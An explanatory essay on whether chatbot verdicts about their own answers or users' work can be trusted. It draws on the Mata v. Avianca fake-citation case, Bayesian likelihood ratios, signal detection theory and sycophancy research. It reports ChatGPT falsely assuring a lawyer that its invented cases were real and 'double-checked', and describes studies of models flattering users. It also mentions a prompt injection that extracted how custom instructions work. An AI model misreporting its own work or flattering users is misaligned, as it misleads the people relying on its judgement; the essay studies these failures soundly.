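# Can a prompt make a chatbot's judgement of its own answers, or of your reasoning, trustworthy?

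## What happens when a chatbot is asked to judge

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT to write and do research, and also to judge whether a calculation is right, a source exists, or a plan or argument is sound. A verdict is the chatbot's judgement of whether a piece of work is correct, sound or good. Many users suspect that these verdicts are too kind or too confident. They try to fix this through the prompt, which is the text they give the model, often by adding "Be brutally honest".

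A well-known example of a chatbot vouching for its own work comes from *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), in the Southern District of New York. Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, believing it was "a highly sophisticated search engine". The phrase is from his sworn declaration, printed in *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog.

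Judge Castel (2023) reviewed the prompts given to ChatGPT in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. The first was to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled" (paused). Later prompts asked for supporting case law, then for specific holdings, then for "more cases". ChatGPT made up the cases. The main one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, came with a docket number, a citation and the names of three judges. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided it confirmed that the decision was not authentic. The docket number belonged to a different case.

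*Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) transcribes screenshots of Schwartz asking ChatGPT about its own work. Schwartz typed "Is varghese a real case", and ChatGPT replied that it was. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT apologised for some earlier confusion, although the screenshots show none, and said that "upon double-checking" the case did exist and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. He then asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT replied that they were real too.

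Schwartz's two accounts agree that ChatGPT said its own inventions were real when he asked it directly. They differ on when he asked, so it is unclear how much harm those answers did. His first affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before one of his filings and that the replies had misled him. In a later declaration, he said he had asked after the court's order of May 4, when he already "highly suspected" that the case was fake, and that the false assurance only confirmed his doubts about ChatGPT. Castel treated the changed account as evidence of bad faith. The Southern District of New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the papers, and their firm.

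### Two kinds of judgement

A user who asks a chatbot "Is Varghese a real case" is requesting a self-assessment, a model's verdict on its own output. People ask for these constantly, often with just "are you sure?" The other common request is for a verdict on the user's own work, such as whether a proof is valid, an essay is any good, or a theory makes sense.

A chatbot's judgement of its own answers can go wrong differently from its judgement of a user's reasoning. When it checks its own answer, whatever led it to make a mistake, such as inventing *Varghese*, may still be present. When it judges the user's reasoning, it starts without having made any error itself, but the user usually has a stake in the answer and often shows it. This can lead to sycophancy, which means giving a user's beliefs, wishes or work more agreement or praise than the evidence warrants. The user's reasoning can also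 be harder to check, because a clerk can look up whether a court case exists but not whether a theory of consciousness is promising.

Schwartz seems to have run into the second problem as well. In his declaration he described his opening prompt as a "broader question about tolling", and said that the general answer matched what he already understood the law to be. The chat log shows that he had told ChatGPT to argue for that side, and he appears to have taken the argument he asked for as a finding.

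### How the reply comes about

Behind a chatbot is a language model, a large neural network that works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model takes in its context, meaning everything it has before it when it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, stored memories, any documents. From this it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. If c is the context and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of a reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

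P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A chatbot produces a judgement by the same process it uses to write a recipe or a poem. The basic model has no separate mechanism for checking whether something is right.

Suppose that after "Is Varghese a real case" the model gives "Yes" a probability of 80% and "No" 20%. About four runs in five will then open with "Yes" and the rest with "No", even though the facts about *Varghese* are the same in every run. The rest of the reply will tend to fit its opening, so a "Yes" will tend to be followed by a citation and perhaps the name of a database. Willison saw something like this when he asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a full summary of the case. The same prompt sometimes produced a realistic fake summary and sometimes an apology that the chatbot could find no information.

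A chatbot's answer also depends on the earlier conversation. The chat in the screenshots is titled "Tolling Montreal Convention Statute", which suggests that Schwartz asked his question in the conversation where ChatGPT had already presented the case as genuine. If so, the model was continuing a text that treated *Varghese* as real.

The probabilities come from training, in which developers first have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This teaches it a great deal about the world and about what different kinds of text look like, but it can reproduce the form of a text without having the knowledge behind it. Lyon (2023), in *Fake Cases Real Consequences*, explained the fake citations by noting that ChatGPT could produce the form of a legal citation but had no connection to the databases that hold the cases.

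Two further kinds of training then shift the probabilities. In the first, people rate or compare answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the sort of answer people prefer. This is a large part of why chatbots are helpful and polite, but it can reward accuracy only as far as the raters can detect it. A rater reading about the Montreal Convention can tell at once that an answer is clear and courteous, but would need a law library to check that the cases it cites exist. In the second, the model works on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass tests, and a computer scores the result, so a pleasing style doesn't help. The score normally covers only the solution, so this training improves the model's verdicts on its own or other people's solutions only indirectly, unless the developers score those verdicts too.

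Willison wrote that chatbots are best thought of as "role-playing conversation simulators", which answer "are you sure?" with "yes, I double-checked" because people commonly do. This is a persuasive account of what happened to Schwartz, but it proves less about AI verdicts in general than it seems to. After enough training on checkable problems, a model's most probable response to "is this proof valid?" may depend heavily on whether the proof is valid. Willison's argument shows that a chatbot can give a verdict regardless of the facts, but how often this happens has to be measured.

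His other claim, that double-checking is "not something it can do", was fair in May 2023 but is now dated, because many chatbots generate working before they answer. If a model is asked whether 391 is prime and must answer at once, it has to choose "yes" or "no" without any working, and it may choose wrongly because 391 looks prime. If it writes out trial divisions first, it will reach 17 × 23 = 391, and that line is then part of the context from which it produces the verdict. The working can therefore improve the answer, and a second pass through it can catch a slip in the first. But the same model produces all of it, so if the model has learned something false about the Montreal Convention, the error can appear in the working as easily as in the answer.

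Tools let a chatbot base its verdict on facts from outside the model. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a few lines of code, another program carries it out, and the result goes into the context. For example, a search for *Varghese* in the right database returns no results, however plausible the name sounds.

This appears to have helped lawyers. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, has logged 2,334 cases. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 logged in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but the figures can't settle the cause, since the count would also fall if lawyers had read about the fines and started checking every citation.

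Searching the web doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. In an Oregon case, *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing a brief with at least 15 fabricated citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces his explanation. He said that his staff had copied the citations from a web page he could no longer find, and that Google's AI search would affirm that many of the fabricated cases were real. He was facing sanctions, and the judges did not accept everything he told them as fact. But his account of the search is plausible, because if an invented case is already on a web page, a search may find that page and present it as confirmation.

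### What people add to the question

Users have noticed the flattery and the false confidence, and have written many prompts to counter both. A typical one is ICAI's *Brutal-Truth Advisory Mode*, from a prompt library. It tells the chatbot to act as a "brutally honest, high-level advisor and mirror", to expose the user's blind spots, and not to validate or flatter. It also tells the chatbot to ground its replies in the "personal truth" it infers between the user's words. This is an odd instruction for an honest critic, because it invites guesses about a person the model knows only from a few lines of text. Nearly the same phrase, "personal truth", appears in a viral prompt that NDTV reported in *Here's How One User Made Their Chatbot Give "Brutally Honest" Advice*. One commenter there recalled asking ChatGPT for cold criticism of some domain names and getting harsh criticism that ended in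 approval.

Other prompts request a procedure ("Double-check your answer"), a number ("Rate your confidence from 0 to 100") or a role ("Act as a hostile reviewer") instead of a tone. The reviewer role also implies that there are faults to find. TechRadar's *I use the 'frenemy' prompt in ChatGPT every day* recommends a standing rule that the chatbot respond with direct, critical analysis whenever a message begins with "Frenemy". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who ask outright for honesty, word their questions neutrally, assign the chatbot a persona, or write their instructions in flat, technical language. Some turn to a different AI system or use AI less.

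An instruction typed into one conversation may not last. SlashGear's *You Can Stop ChatGPT (And Other AI Chatbots) From Glazing* reports that ChatGPT slipped back into agreeing and the prompt had to be entered again, so it suggests using the settings menu, where ChatGPT has a feature called custom instructions. Boston College's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes two boxes, one for what the user wants the chatbot to know about them and one for how it should respond. When the feature was new, people who filled in these boxes were still using the same underlying model as everyone else. Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* passed on what another user had got ChatGPT to reveal, which was that the profile went into the context as ordinary text, with a note that it was "shown to you in all conversations".

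Such text can still have a strong effect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) created chatbots with different degrees of sycophancy from a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction. One version was told to put accuracy and independent judgement ahead of needless agreement. Two others were told to be agreeable, one mildly and one extremely, and a fourth got no persona instructions. Every popular request, such as "double-check", works the same way, by adding words to the context that change the probabilities of what the chatbot writes next. If the chatbot has tools, "double-check" may also trigger a search, but otherwise it can only lead to more text.

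### What would make a verdict trustworthy

A verdict counts as trustworthy here if it would have been different had the work been wrong. ChatGPT's "yes" about *Varghese* fails this test, because the case was fake and ChatGPT would presumably have given the same answer if it had been real.

Schwartz had a better check available in Fastcase, his firm's research service. Of the eight cases he gave the court in April 2023, he had found two there. The other six came only from ChatGPT, and those were the fakes. Fastcase had separated the real cases from the invented ones, but his access to federal cases was limited, which gave him an excuse to treat a missing case as a gap in the database. When he couldn't find *Varghese*, he thought "Maybe it's unpublished", according to his testimony, which Castel quoted.

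By this standard, a true verdict can still be untrustworthy. If Schwartz had asked ChatGPT about one of the two real cases, a "yes" would have been correct but would have given him almost no information, because ChatGPT also said "yes" to the fakes. Similarly, a critic who finds fault with every essay will be right about the bad ones, but their criticism of any particular essay is no sign that it is bad. Trustworthiness is also a property of the model together with its prompt, context, tools and type of task, so the same chatbot may deserve trust on arithmetic but none on aviation law.

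If a user adds "be brutally honest" and gets a harsher reply, that shows the words changed the reply, but not whether they made it more trustworthy. To test that, someone has to use the same prompt with both sound and flawed work and see whether the chatbot's verdicts differ.

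## When a verdict is evidence, and how strong

Testing a prompt on both sound and flawed work gives two numbers: how often the chatbot approves the sound work and how often it approves the flawed work. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of an approval. In general, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a verdict is if the work is sound than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(verdict | sound) ÷ P(verdict | unsound)

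P stands for probability and the bar means "given that the work is". A ratio above 1 counts in favour of the work, and one below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is 1, the verdict is no evidence, because the judge would have given it as often either way. The ratio for ChatGPT's "yes" about *Varghese* was probably close to 1. Doctors rate diagnostic tests with the same ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives as a test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate.

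How much to believe after hearing a verdict also depends on the base rate, which is the share of work of that kind that is sound. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the work is sound divided by the chance that it isn't. A 2% chance therefore means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

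### What praise is worth

Suppose that 2% of amateur scientific theories are sound. The figure is invented, but a low one seems right. The LessWrong user eggsyntax warns in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025) that many more people have wrongly believed they made a breakthrough with a chatbot than have made one.

Suppose also that a chatbot praises 95% of sound theories and 80% of unsound ones. The ratio for praise is 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19, so praise raises the odds that a theory is sound from 1:49 to 1.19:49, a chance of about 2.4%. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 theories, 20 are sound, and the chatbot praises 19 of them along with 784 of the 980 unsound ones, so 19 of the 803 praised theories are sound.

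A more selective judge might approve 60% of sound theories and 10% of unsound ones, a ratio of 6. It would approve 12 sound theories and 98 unsound ones, so an approved theory would have a 12 in 110 chance of being sound, or about 11%. The approval is good evidence, but the theory is still probably unsound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incremental evidence (how far something moves a probability) from total evidence (where the probability ends up). Confusing the two leads to the base-rate fallacy. If half of all theories were sound, the selective judge's approval would raise the chance that a theory is sound to 86%, and the flattering chatbot's praise would raise it to 54%.

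The flattering chatbot's praise is weak evidence almost entirely because it also praises 80% of unsound theories. Even if it praised every sound theory, the ratio would only rise to 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25. No judge's approval can have a ratio larger than one divided by the share of unsound work it approves. People who want to know how seriously to take a chatbot's approval therefore need to find out how often it approves bad work, but few have a reason to show it any on purpose.

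### What criticism from a flatterer is worth

The flattering chatbot criticises 5% of sound theories and 20% of unsound ones. Its criticism is therefore four times as likely if the theory is unsound, and it lowers the chance that the theory is sound from 2% to about 0.5%. Its criticism is much stronger evidence than its praise. For the selective judge, approval is the stronger evidence. It criticises 40% of sound theories and 90% of unsound ones, so its criticism divides the odds that a theory is sound by only 2.25, while its approval multiplies them by 6.

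*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) derives the general reason for this from the rules of probability. Before asking, a person can work out what they would believe after each possible verdict. The average of those beliefs, weighted by how likely each verdict is, must equal what they believe now. For the flattering chatbot, the sum is 80.3% × 2.37% + 19.7% × 0.51% = 2%. Because praise is the likely verdict, it can raise the belief only a little, and the unlikely verdict must lower it by more.

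Some real AI judges look a lot like the flatterer. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. They compared the verdicts with human experts' labels for six of the models that wrote the feedback. The judges mostly accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At 96% and 25%, an approval counts in favour of the feedback by a factor of about 1.3, and a rejection counts against it by a factor of about 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching bad feedback, accepting 83.8% of the valid items and rejecting 53.5% of the invalid ones, which gives factors of 1.8 for an approval and 3.3 against for a rejection. These are models from 2024 and 2025 on one kind of task, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current chatbots.

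The base rate matters here too. About 92.5% of the feedback was valid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right 92.5% of the time, compared with about 91% for a judge with the round figures above. Despite the factor of 6, about two in three of that judge's rejections would have been mistaken, because there was so little bad feedback.

A lenient judge's silence about faults is even weaker evidence of quality than its praise. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that monitored agents carrying out transactions. The judge caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect, and in one part of the study it flagged nothing. When such a judge flags nothing, there could still be almost any number of faults.

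### Discrimination, threshold and calibration

A judge's approval rates depend on its discrimination (d′), which is how well its verdicts separate sound work from unsound work, and its threshold (c), which is how much apparent merit it requires before approving. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study uncertain perceptual decisions. In this theory, each piece of work gives the judge some impression of merit, and the judge approves the work if that impression is above its threshold. Sound work gives a better impression on average, but some unsound work gives a better impression than some sound work.

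Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. If H is the share of sound work a judge approves and F is the share of unsound work it approves, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell the two kinds apart. A positive c means the judge is strict, and a negative c means it is lenient.

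The table applies the formulas to the two judges above. The middle row shows an imaginary version of the flattering chatbot with the selective judge's threshold but no improvement in discrimination.

| Judge | Approves sound | Approves unsound | d′ | c | Ratio for an approval | Factor against, for a criticism | A 2% chance becomes, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 | 1.19 | 4.0 | 2.4% |
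| Flattering, made strict | 46% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.9% |
| Selective | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 6.0 | 2.25 | 10.9% |

Approval from the stricter version is better evidence than approval from the lenient one, even though the judge is no better at telling sound theories from unsound ones. But the stricter version's criticism is much weaker evidence, and it rejects more than half of the sound theories. An instruction such as "be brutally honest" could in principle change either quantity.

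Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one. Dong and colleagues tested two models on deciding whether a request called for a tool. Averaged over the cases that needed a tool and the cases that didn't, their scores were almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time, including in many cases where it shouldn't have. On a separate test of whether an action was wise, one release of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model leaned strict and another leaned lenient, which suggests that an update can turn a strict judge into a lenient one. Some apparent strictness also had little to do with the merit of the action. When the researchers reversed the question so that "No" meant going ahead, they found that four of the 16 models tested mostly just preferred to answer "No".

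The way someone presents the work can also shift the threshold. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. Without one, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. A plausible explanation lowered that rate by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on its type, but it also lowered the rejection rate for right answers by about 11 points. The threshold had moved towards acceptance, and average d′ showed no clear change. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so accuracy alone would hardly have shown the shift. Calculated from the average rates, the ratio for an approval fell from about 1.33 to 1.24.

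The formulas for d′ and c assume that impressions of merit are equally spread out for sound and unsound work. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a version of that assumption on three small models answering trivia questions, and it failed in all 42 conditions. So for a chatbot, d′ and c are better used as rough descriptions than as exact measurements.

Calibration is a different property from both. It is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. A perfectly calibrated judge satisfies

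P(right | stated confidence is p) = p

for every value of p that it uses. Imagine a judge that gives every amateur theory a 2% chance of being sound. Exactly 2% of them are sound, so its calibration is perfect. But it gives the same answer for the good theories as for the bad ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and d′ is 0. The opposite failure is also possible. A judge that gave every sound theory 60% and every unsound one 40% would be badly calibrated and would discriminate perfectly, and anyone who had seen its track record could read the truth straight off. A track record can correct poor calibration in this way, but it can't supply discrimination that the judge lacks.

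Cacioli makes the same argument and adds a real pair of models.

The average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.089) than for Mistral-7B-Instruct (0.112), but Mistral had a higher discrimination score (1.97 against 1.39). Llama did better, 0.773 to 0.713, on another measure in the same study, which is in effect the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. Cacioli also warns that Mistral's discrimination score depends on how the data are grouped, though the argument does not rely on this example.

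### Finding out the rates

Most people have no idea how often their chatbot approves unsound work, and they can't learn it from its verdicts on work of unknown quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates H and F from a set of cases with known answers, then uses them to correct the judge's overall approval rate, A. In the notation used here, the correction is:

share of work that is sound = (A − F) ÷ (H − F)

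The flattering chatbot approves 80.3% of all theories, and (0.803 − 0.80) ÷ (0.95 − 0.80) gives the true 2%. But if by chance it approved 81.3% of a batch, just one percentage point more, the formula would give 8.7%, more than four times the true figure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when H and F are close together.

A user can run a small version of the test by giving the chatbot ten pieces of work with known flaws. Suppose it rejects all ten. A judge that wrongly approves 26% of flawed work would still reject all ten about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. So this result can't rule out a false approval rate of about a quarter or guarantee a ratio above about 4. The flaws also have to resemble the ones the user is worried about, because a chatbot that catches every planted arithmetic slip may still praise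 a theory that is wrong for a subtler reason.

### Asking again until the answer is yes

A user who dislikes a verdict can reword the question and try again. If a judge wrongly approves unsound work 30% of the time, and its answers to different wordings are independent, the chance that it rejects the work under all five of five wordings is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one approval is about 83%. For k wordings and a false approval rate of F, that chance is 1 − (1 − F)ᵏ.

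If the same judge approves sound work 90% of the time and unsound work 30% of the time, one approval has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3. But if the user asks five times, sound work almost always gets at least one approval and unsound work gets one 83% of the time, so "it approved in the end" has a ratio of only 1.2, like an approval from the flattering judge. If the user had instead decided beforehand to accept the work only if all five answers were approvals, sound work would have passed 59% of the time and unsound work 0.24% of the time, for a ratio of 243.

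Real answers are not independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, the 83% would fall to about 32% and the 243 to about 3. Rewording probably changes a verdict more often than plain repetition does. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median language-model judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, averaged over twelve tests for bias. GPT-4o, from 2024, changed 8.7, so the newer models were no steadier.

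Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often trying different models and prompt wordings could produce a false finding. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social-science tasks, using several wordings of each prompt, and ran statistical tests on the labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect, at least one combination of model and wording produced a statistically significant result. Most users would not search this widely, since the study switched models as well as rewording prompts. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

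Repeated checks work well when the rule for combining them is set in advance. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had models check a proof several times, first whole and then in progressively smaller parts, and reject it if any check found an error. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini in a single pass accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and, judging by its published score, about 34% of the flawed ones. With repeated checks, it accepted 85.0% and 18.4%. Approval became stronger evidence that a proof was correct, with its likelihood ratio rising from about 2.7 to 4.6, while rejection became weaker evidence of a flaw, with its ratio falling from about 8 to 5.4. Most of this change came from a stricter threshold, since d′, which measures how well the model separates correct from flawed proofs, rose only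 from about 1.8 to 1.9. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a similar rule and explains that extra runs can add objections but never remove them, so they catch more errors but also reject more sound proofs.

A user who fixes the question and the number of tries can still go wrong by counting the praise and explaining away the criticism. Suppose someone with an unsound theory has 20 independent conversations with the flattering chatbot, and gets praise in 16 and criticism in four. Counting only the praise raises their confidence in the theory from 2% to about 24%, while counting everything lowers it to about 0.1%. Someone who counts only the praise could predict before starting that their confidence would rise, which Yudkowsky's rule forbids.

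His own example is the priest Friedrich Spee, who wrote in 1631 that witch-hunters treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt. Similarly, eggsyntax lists among the warning signs of a false breakthrough that the chatbot has told the user their scepticism shows the idea is valid. Neither doubt nor confidence is evidence for a theory if both count in its favour.

Before asking, the user should decide what to ask, how many times to ask it and how much weight to give each possible answer, and then count every answer. eggsyntax advises deciding the weight in advance, and warns against taking a critical answer back to the chatbot that helped to develop the idea. That chatbot will probably argue against the criticism whether or not the criticism is right, so its rebuttal has a likelihood ratio near 1. If the first question was unclear, it is reasonable to ask a better one, provided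 the user would also have thrown out the first answer if it had been praise.

### Whether the reasons matter more than the verdict

All of this may seem beside the point to someone who never relies on a bare yes or no. Chatbots give reasons, and a good reason is good whoever gives it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, defends a version of this view. Once a listener knows an argument in full, he argues, the speaker's standing adds almost nothing:

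P(true | argument, authority) = P(true | argument)

This is right about reasons the user can check. Suppose a chatbot rejects a proof because line 4 divides by a − b, when line 1 set a equal to b. The user sees the division by zero and knows the proof is broken. It doesn't matter whether the chatbot flatters or criticises everyone, because the user is no longer relying on its verdict.

Huang and colleagues read the models' objections to proofs that human graders had marked as correct. Of ten such objections from Gemini 3 Pro, all counted as mistakes by the benchmark, eight identified critical errors that the graders had missed. Of 20 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, 18 were nonsense. The samples are small and cover only disputed proofs, so they don't show how often either model is right overall. But someone who couldn't follow the mathematics might have found both sets equally convincing,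 and could only have told them apart by knowing which model to trust.

Yudkowsky himself says that an argument is only "impressive noises" to a listener who lacks the knowledge to follow it, and that believing it then comes down to authority again. So a reason the user can't check is just part of the verdict. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more often the judge gives such reasons for sound work than for unsound work. A chatbot that can write a convincing paragraph about any theory gives them equally often for both.

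Unchecked reasons can even do harm. When Cai and colleagues added a plausible explanation to answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", the judge accepted 36% to 39% of them, compared with 10% when generic filler replaced the explanation. The judges were models, not people, but they had the image and could have checked the explanation against it.

Many reasons fall in between, because the user can follow part of the argument. One early commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objected that people seldom present everything that convinced them, and often present only a small part of it. A later commenter pointed out that a single flaw can invalidate an argument, that a partial check may miss it, and that listeners tend to overestimate how much they have understood. It is therefore safer to give a reason its own weight only after checking it. For example, ChatGPT's claim that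 *Varghese* was on Westlaw should have carried no weight until someone searched for the case there.

Reasons also help more with criticism than with praise. A user can sometimes refute a proof by confirming one error the judge found, but can't show that it is sound by confirming one strength. A judge usually approves because it looked for problems and found none, and the user can't confirm that without searching for problems too. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence. So even a user who understands every sentence of a favourable review is mostly relying on the judge's record, unless the review includes working that settles the question, as 17 × 23 = 391 settles whether 391 is prime.

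## Why the verdict depends on who asks and how

A chatbot's record as a judge is only useful if it holds for the person asking. Someone might test a chatbot on ten flawed essays by strangers, see it reject nine, and then paste in their own essay with the words "I'm really proud of this one". If those words make approval more likely, the test overstates how reliably the chatbot would reject their essay if it were flawed.

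### What counts as sycophancy

A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, so agreement is sycophancy only when it goes beyond what the evidence supports. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only "inappropriate agreement" as sycophancy, where a reply validates something it should have corrected or qualified.

A warm reply isn't necessarily sycophantic, since it can still point out every flaw. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, told their annotators not to count empathy as sycophancy unless the reply also endorsed the user's framing or conclusion. Leaving out a fatal flaw in the user's work can make even a businesslike reply sycophantic.

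An honest error is one the model would make no matter who asked. A model that has learned a wrong date for the Montreal Convention will give it both to a user who already believes it and to a user with no opinion. To tell an honest error from one made to agree with the user, a researcher has to know what the model answers when the user expresses no view.

A model can also look like it is flattering the user when it has a stable leaning that happens to match theirs. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested for this by having the user take each side of a question in turn. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, favoured books over movies whichever the user preferred. It agreed 90% of the time when the user preferred books, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies. On cats and dogs, however, it agreed with whichever side the user took.

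Sycophancy is hardest to distinguish from warranted updating, because users sometimes know things the model doesn't. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support the model had at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be right. Bayes' rule illustrates this with an idealised case. Suppose a model gives option B a 90% chance of being correct, option A 4%, and two other options 3% each. A user says the answer is A. If such users are right half the time and spread their mistakes evenly, they are three times as likely to say A when it is right as when it is wrong. The model should then raise A to about 11%, lower B to about 83%, and still answer B. Switching to A would give the user's word too much weight. If the claim came from a source that is right 90% of the time, the ratio would be 27, A would rise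 to 53%, and switching would be reasonable even if A later proved false.

Real conversations rarely come with such numbers, and specialists often disagree about individual cases. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) cites a survey by Ye and colleagues in which 94.3% of experts called AI sycophancy a problem. Their agreement on individual cases was only 0.184, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sycophancy rates are therefore hard to compare between studies that define it differently.

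### The same text, liked and disliked

Concern about sycophancy predates good measurements of it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes a 2021 warning from Ajeya Cotra, who illustrated one way AI training could go wrong by describing people who do whatever makes someone happy in the short term. Early tests mostly had users state a political or philosophical view before a multiple-choice question.

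In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary use. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems. They repeated each request with one extra sentence, such as "I really like the poem", "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". They used GPT-4 to judge whether each new comment was more positive than the original.

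The comments were often more positive when the user liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it. Since the text was the same each time, its quality can't explain the difference.

Other tests in the study gave similar results. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27% (for Llama 2). In another test, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, for example John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. The assistants often went along with the mistake, although the researchers had used only poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked.

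These models are three years old, and the size of the effect now varies greatly between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 test messages to invite sycophancy. Before they added any information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best of 14 models to 47.88% for the worst.

### Ratings that reward agreement

One possible explanation is that chatbots are trained on human ratings. Developers usually use the ratings to train a second model, called a preference model, which predicts people's choices and scores the chatbot's answers. If raters favour agreement even slightly, the preference model can learn to give it higher scores, and the chatbot can then learn to agree.

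Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had used in training, to see whether raters favored answers that matched the user's beliefs. They described each pair by 23 features and tested which ones predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. The raters also favored truthful answers.

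They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters who couldn't look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. So ratings can reward sycophancy even if no rater wants flattery, because a well-argued falsehood is hard to recognise.

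It is less clear how much of the sycophancy comes from this. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the stage that uses the preference model, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. When the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of several answers, some forms decreased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence as mostly observational and says it often doesn't establish whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or the two together.

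Bhattacharjee and colleagues weakened the explanation further by checking whether the user had been right. They graded answers from three sets of human ratings. In each set, the preferred and rejected answers were most commonly equally agreeable. When they differed, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Many of the clear margins were in cases where the user was right and agreeing was correct.

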